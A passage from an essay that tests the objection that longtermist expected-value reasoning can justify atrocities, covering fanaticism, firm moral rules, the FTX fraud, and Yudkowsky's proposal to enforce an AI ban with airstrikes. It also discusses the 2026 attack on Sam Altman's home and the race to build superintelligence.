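When $d$ is more than one in a million, the bracket is negative, so the strike does more expected harm than good for every $N$, and the harm grows with $N$. Even a small risk of escalation could push $d$ above that level. If the attack had a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting a general nuclear war, and one such war in a thousand ended humanity, $d$ would be one in 100,000, ten times the danger that the strike removed. With $N$ at $10^{14}$, the net increase in risk would mean a loss of 900 million expected lives, on top of the 83 million dead. A president who cared only about the far future would then have an overwhelming reason not to attack.

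But the result depends on $d$. If it were one in two million, the strike would have the higher expected value once $N$ passed 166 trillion. If the attacker's chance of success were one in a thousand, even the dangerous strike I have just described would have the higher expected value for a large enough $N$. A massacre that nobody could trace might add hardly any risk. The calculation therefore gives a strong argument against this particular attack, but not a principled ban on killing.

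$N$ is no easier to estimate. If each century brings ten billion new lives and a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the expected future contains only about a trillion people, and the expected-value case for the strike fails even when $d$ is zero. The risk would have to stay below roughly 0.012 per cent per century for $N$ to exceed 83 trillion. Ord thinks the danger may be concentrated in the next few centuries, which would make $N$ large, but the verdict on the strike would then depend on a guess about how safe the world will be thousands of years from now.

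Torres has a good answer to this line of defence, though they gave it in a dispute about whether to save lives in rich or poor countries. They argued that a theory which implies we should kill babies has gone seriously wrong, even if there are practical reasons not to kill them. Belfield replied that this is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, and that other ethical views can also justify such acts. He is right, but strong longtermism makes the problem worse. For an ordinary utilitarian who counts only the living, the chance of doomsday must be close to 1 per cent before the strike saves as many lives in expectation as it takes, whereas one in a million is enough for someone who counts $10^{14}$ future people.

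### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to avoid the problem is to stop letting very small probabilities determine what we do. Greaves and MacAskill consider the worry about "fanaticism" one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. Their example is a gamble that gives up the certainty of saving a thousand lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas worked out what someone who rejects the gamble must accept. Their argument starts with a sure, modest benefit and moves through a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning and a much larger prize. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble, a tiny chance of an enormous prize, must be better than the sure benefit. To avoid this conclusion while keeping one's preferences consistent, one must at some step turn down an arbitrarily large increase in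 the prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in probability. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that this is too much to accept in order to reject the gamble.

Even if ignoring very small probabilities is worth the drawbacks, it probably doesn't save Germany. The president acts on a one-in-a-million chance of doomsday. That is about the same as the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. A cut-off low enough to justify wearing helmets would also permit the president's reasoning. It would, however, block the version of the example in which the chance of doomsday is only $10^{-44}$.

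### Firm rules and the fraud at FTX

A better defence is to adopt a rule against atrocities and keep to it even when a calculation favours breaking it. Someone who aims for good consequences can still accept such a rule. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* compares following one to investing, where people who think they can spot the best shares usually do better by holding a bit of everything. Its author finds it almost impossible to distinguish mentally between a 0.0001 per cent chance and a 0.000001 per cent chance, and suspects that the thrill of helping to create a galactic civilization would raise the estimate. If most calculations in favour of a massacre are mistaken, someone who wants the best results should distrust their own. A movement known to make exceptions would also lose the trust of everyone those exceptions might harm.

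Greaves and MacAskill give a good example of such an error. They suggest that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, "perhaps by violence". They use the case to ask whether people who know they are overlooking something important should still rely on expected value. They answer yes, because a decision can be rational given what the person knew at the time. A longtermist who killed to spread Christianity may therefore have been rational, but a firm rule against killing would have protected the victims.

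Someone who keeps such a rule only for its good results may break it when the results of breaking it look good enough. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, may be an example. *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of MacAskill's book written before FTX collapsed in November 2022, says that he became an effective altruist as an undergraduate at MIT. It describes the movement's altruism as "bounded", meaning that it respects the rights of others. When the review was written, Bankman-Fried had already become one of the largest funders of longtermist projects. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted him of fraud for taking billions of dollars of his customers' money.

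Sam Bankman-Fried's motive is disputed. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fit within utilitarianism. But he told a Vox journalist after the collapse that his talk of ethics had largely been a front, and at his trial he denied intending to defraud anyone. Ambition and fear of losing the company could by themselves explain much of what he did. Ord's warning about integrity, in print since 2020, did not restrain him, one of the movement's most important donors, though nobody can know how many others it did restrain.

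## The objection in the debate over AI risk

Torres's recent writing is mostly about artificial intelligence, and in it Torres applies the objection to two opposing groups. One group is people so afraid of AI that they would risk a nuclear war to stop it. The other is people who believe AI could kill everyone but are building it anyway because they expect a utopia if it goes well.

Torres places both groups in the "TESCREAL" movement. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason. It has little to do with Popper's rationalism.

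The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, finds the label "TESCREAL" useful for pointing out shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes the deaths of sick people whom AI could have helped. Yet both expect AI to shape humanity's whole future and want our descendants to spread across the stars. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas under the label as accepting them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. This is a serious problem for the objection, because it depends on particular premises about how valuable the future is and what means are justified to secure it, and belonging to a movement doesn't show that someone holds those premises.

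### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

In March 2023 an open letter called for AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the proposal was too weak. He wrote in *Time* that he expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions. He argued that nobody knew how to make such a system care about human beings, and that if the first attempt failed, nobody would be left to try again.

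Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful models. Governments would shut down the big clusters of specialized chips, track every chip sold and keep lowering the limit on computing power, with no exception for their own armies. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange.

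Torres summarized the proposal fairly in Farsight, then wrote that the reasoning behind it was that a nuclear war might kill five billion people, but three billion would remain to carry on civilization and "potentially create utopia". Torres added the utopia; Yudkowsky's article doesn't mention space colonies or count future people. Its most personal passage is about a child called Nina, who had just lost her first tooth and might not live to grow up. Yudkowsky may also value the far future, but his published argument doesn't depend on that.

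Sandberg replied that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's article, which proposes airstrikes, if airstrikes count as violence and Yudkowsky counts as a longtermist. Sandberg also told Farsight that critics should look at what people actually propose, and the airstrikes are an actual proposal.

Within two days Yudkowsky clarified that he had not suggested using nuclear weapons and that he supported the taboo on using them first. He said he meant that countries should be ready to destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 as a precedent.

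*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps the proposal. A hostile review in Reason magazine quotes the book's call to destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". Yudkowsky and Soares accept the nuclear risk because, they argue, data centres "can kill more people than nuclear weapons", so they too are comparing numbers of deaths.

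### When only living people count

A 10 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Someone can find that intolerable without caring about digital people in other galaxies, or even about their own great-grandchildren. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive soon, and that hardly any of them have changed their lives because of a one-in-a-billion chance.

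The same arithmetic covers the nuclear risk. Suppose a strike on a data centre lowers the probability of extinction by $p$ and raises the probability of a nuclear war by $q$, and that the war would kill five billion people, as Torres assumed. If we count only the living, the strike saves more lives than it costs when

$$p \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 > q \times 5{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

which means when $q$ is less than 1.6 times $p$. A strike that cut the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points would be worth a 15-point rise in the chance of nuclear war. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain without a ban. If a single strike really made the difference, the calculation would favour it even if a nuclear war was sure to follow.

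Counting future people can change whether a strike seems justified when it would reduce the risk of extinction only slightly. Someone who counts only the living should accept a strike that is certain to cause nuclear war only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 62.5 percentage points. For someone who counts $10^{14}$ future people, a cut of 0.005 percentage points is enough, provided the war doesn't itself end humanity. Torres is therefore right that longtermism can make a person much easier to persuade that such a strike is justified.

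Someone who is confident enough of a catastrophe can reach Torres's conclusion about extreme means without Torres's premises about the future, though. If the chance of doomsday in Häggström's example were 10 per cent, bombing Germany would kill 83 million people and avert 800 million expected deaths. A threshold view gives limited protection here too, because even if killing is 1,000 times as bad as failing to save, removing the whole 10 per cent risk would justify killing almost 800,000 people.

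But people can at least use evidence to argue about the probability. Lawfare, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls their central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. If the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand, the expected deaths fall from 800 million to 800,000. A risk that size would still justify a lot of safety research, but it wouldn't justify risking a nuclear war.

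### Force by states and violence by individuals

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky defends his proposal by distinguishing lawful from unlawful force. He argues that in a well-run state, people can predict lawful force and avoid it. Under his treaty, a company could avoid force by not trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Germans in Häggström's example could have done nothing to stop the attack.

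The distinction works well for the data centre's owner, but not for the people who would die if the strike led to a nuclear war, because they broke no rule and could not have avoided the consequences. Yudkowsky discusses a case in which North Korea builds a secret data centre and ignores a warning to shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond to a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk.

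Popper hoped for an international police force, so he might have approved of a treaty among willing states. But some countries would probably refuse to join because they did not believe in the danger, and the signatories would then be bombing people they had failed to convince. Popper expected disputes over ideal societies to end with similar force against people who could not be persuaded, although this dispute is about an evil rather than an ideal.

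Brennan answers Torres that governments have weighed nuclear risk against other dangers since 1945. NATO's help for Ukraine, for example, may have raised the chance of a Russian nuclear strike, but that doesn't mean NATO should have withheld it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks accepting any nuclear risk is fanatical. However, Brennan goes too far in calling Yudkowsky's argument "no different" from those calculations, because bombing a country that has attacked nobody is a bigger step than arming one that has been invaded. Brennan's other point is harder for Torres to answer. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce it without some threat of military force. Trade sanctions might be enough, but Torres would need to say what should happen if they failed.

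Yudkowsky opposes violence by individuals mainly because it wouldn't work. A ban has to hold everywhere, and if someone stopped one executive or company, others would buy the same chips and carry on. He compares such violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which does nothing for the child, however desperate the parent. One commenter objected that an attacker would see Altman as part of the cause, whereas nobody thinks the puppies cause the cancer. The objection is fair, because Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to hold back to someone who believes that an attack would delay AI by even a year. The argument about predictable force would count against the attack even if the attack worked.

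### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026).

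According to court documents, he wrote a text about AI and "our impending extinction". Local News Matters (2026) reports that the document officers found allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. Journalists from Longview Investigations had interviewed him in January, after he wrote to one of them about "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of murdering a health-insurance executive. He told them that arguments by Yudkowsky and others had first made him worry about AI. When they asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said that one person would not make much difference.

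If the charges are true, he already understood Yudkowsky's main argument against individual violence and carried out the attack anyway. The police say he hoped others would follow his example, which may be why he thought one attack could matter. His lawyer said he was autistic and having a mental health crisis. The interviewer had found him earnest and cogent.

Neither the interview nor the prosecutors' account mentions a future utopia or the value of unborn generations. The attack is therefore poor evidence that longtermism leads to violence. It fits better with a broader fear of catastrophe, which Tech Policy Press also sees in Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Kaczynski spent nearly 20 years sending bombs because he thought modern technology was a disaster for humanity, not because he wanted a technological utopia.

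AI-risk organizations condemned the attack at once. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect had posted 34 messages on the group's public chat server over about two years, but held no role and attended no events. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would be left to act alone. Stop AI, a protest group, also condemned the violence and told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that the suspect had never been a member. In November 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from one of Stop AI's founders. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) uses that episode to blame "doomers" for the violence.

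Other incidents had different causes or no clear cause. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who slipped into the lobby of the AI company Anthropic and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. In December 2026, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Anthropic's chatbot, apparently as a joke, that he would blow up the company's headquarters, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

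The Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community around San Francisco, are a deadlier case. News reports link them to six deaths between 2022 and January 2025, including those of a landlord in California, a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's associates. They shared the rationalists' fear of AI, but also held militant vegan beliefs and unusual theories about the mind. Prosecutors allege that an associate killed the landlord to stop him testifying against other members, a motive unrelated to AI or the far future.

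### Building AI in the hope of utopia

Torres told the journalist Tom Midlane, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, in 2025 that people founded the AI companies "almost entirely" because of utopian ideologies, although capitalism was a large part of what drives them now. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, from 2026, Torres argues that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are risking everyone's life for a "cosmic utopia" of uploaded minds. They report that Amodei puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25 per cent and Elon Musk puts it at 20. (Amodei's own phrase, at an Axios event in September 2025, was that things might go "really, really badly", which could cover more than extinction.)

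Torres also argues that the utopia would be a form of extinction. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Altman thinks people can survive superintelligence only by merging with it, and Torres holds that digital minds would no longer be human. But Altman has said that a merger could take many forms, even a close friendship with a chatbot. Torres's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (*The Nation*, July 2026) quotes a newer statement by Altman that OpenAI wants to "augment and elevate people" rather than replace them. Torres thinks the statement was meant to soothe the public. That may be true, but if so, Altman's older remarks about merging deserve some caution too.

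Even if these executives do want a posthuman utopia, longtermism gives them little reason to hurry. Suppose $10^{14}$ people will live over the next million years. A ten-year delay would mean at most about a billion fewer lives, whereas a 25 per cent chance of extinction would mean 25 trillion fewer in expectation. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by just over 0.001 percentage points.

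Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who expects AI to abolish death, has a better argument for haste. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would mean about 600 million deaths, or 7.5 per cent of the world's population. That person could accept several extra percentage points of extinction risk to avoid the delay. Torres's strongest personal evidence about Altman is that Altman signed up with a company to preserve his brain and expects uploading within his lifetime. This looks more like a wish to live forever than concern for the distant future.

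A longtermist could still justify building AI quickly if a more reckless rival would otherwise build it first. Amodei makes this kind of argument about democracies and China. The rival can reason the same way, in which case all sides build faster.

Torres's complaint about consent is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Torres calls the race to superintelligence a form of tyranny, since a few companies are risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. An executive who believes there is a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone is accepting two billion expected deaths, whether the aim is utopia, profit or beating China. Torres wants the public to respond with boycotts, protests and pressure on politicians. They also say that a sane society would shut the companies down and put their chief executives on trial, which would require the force of law, as Yudkowsky's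 treaty would.
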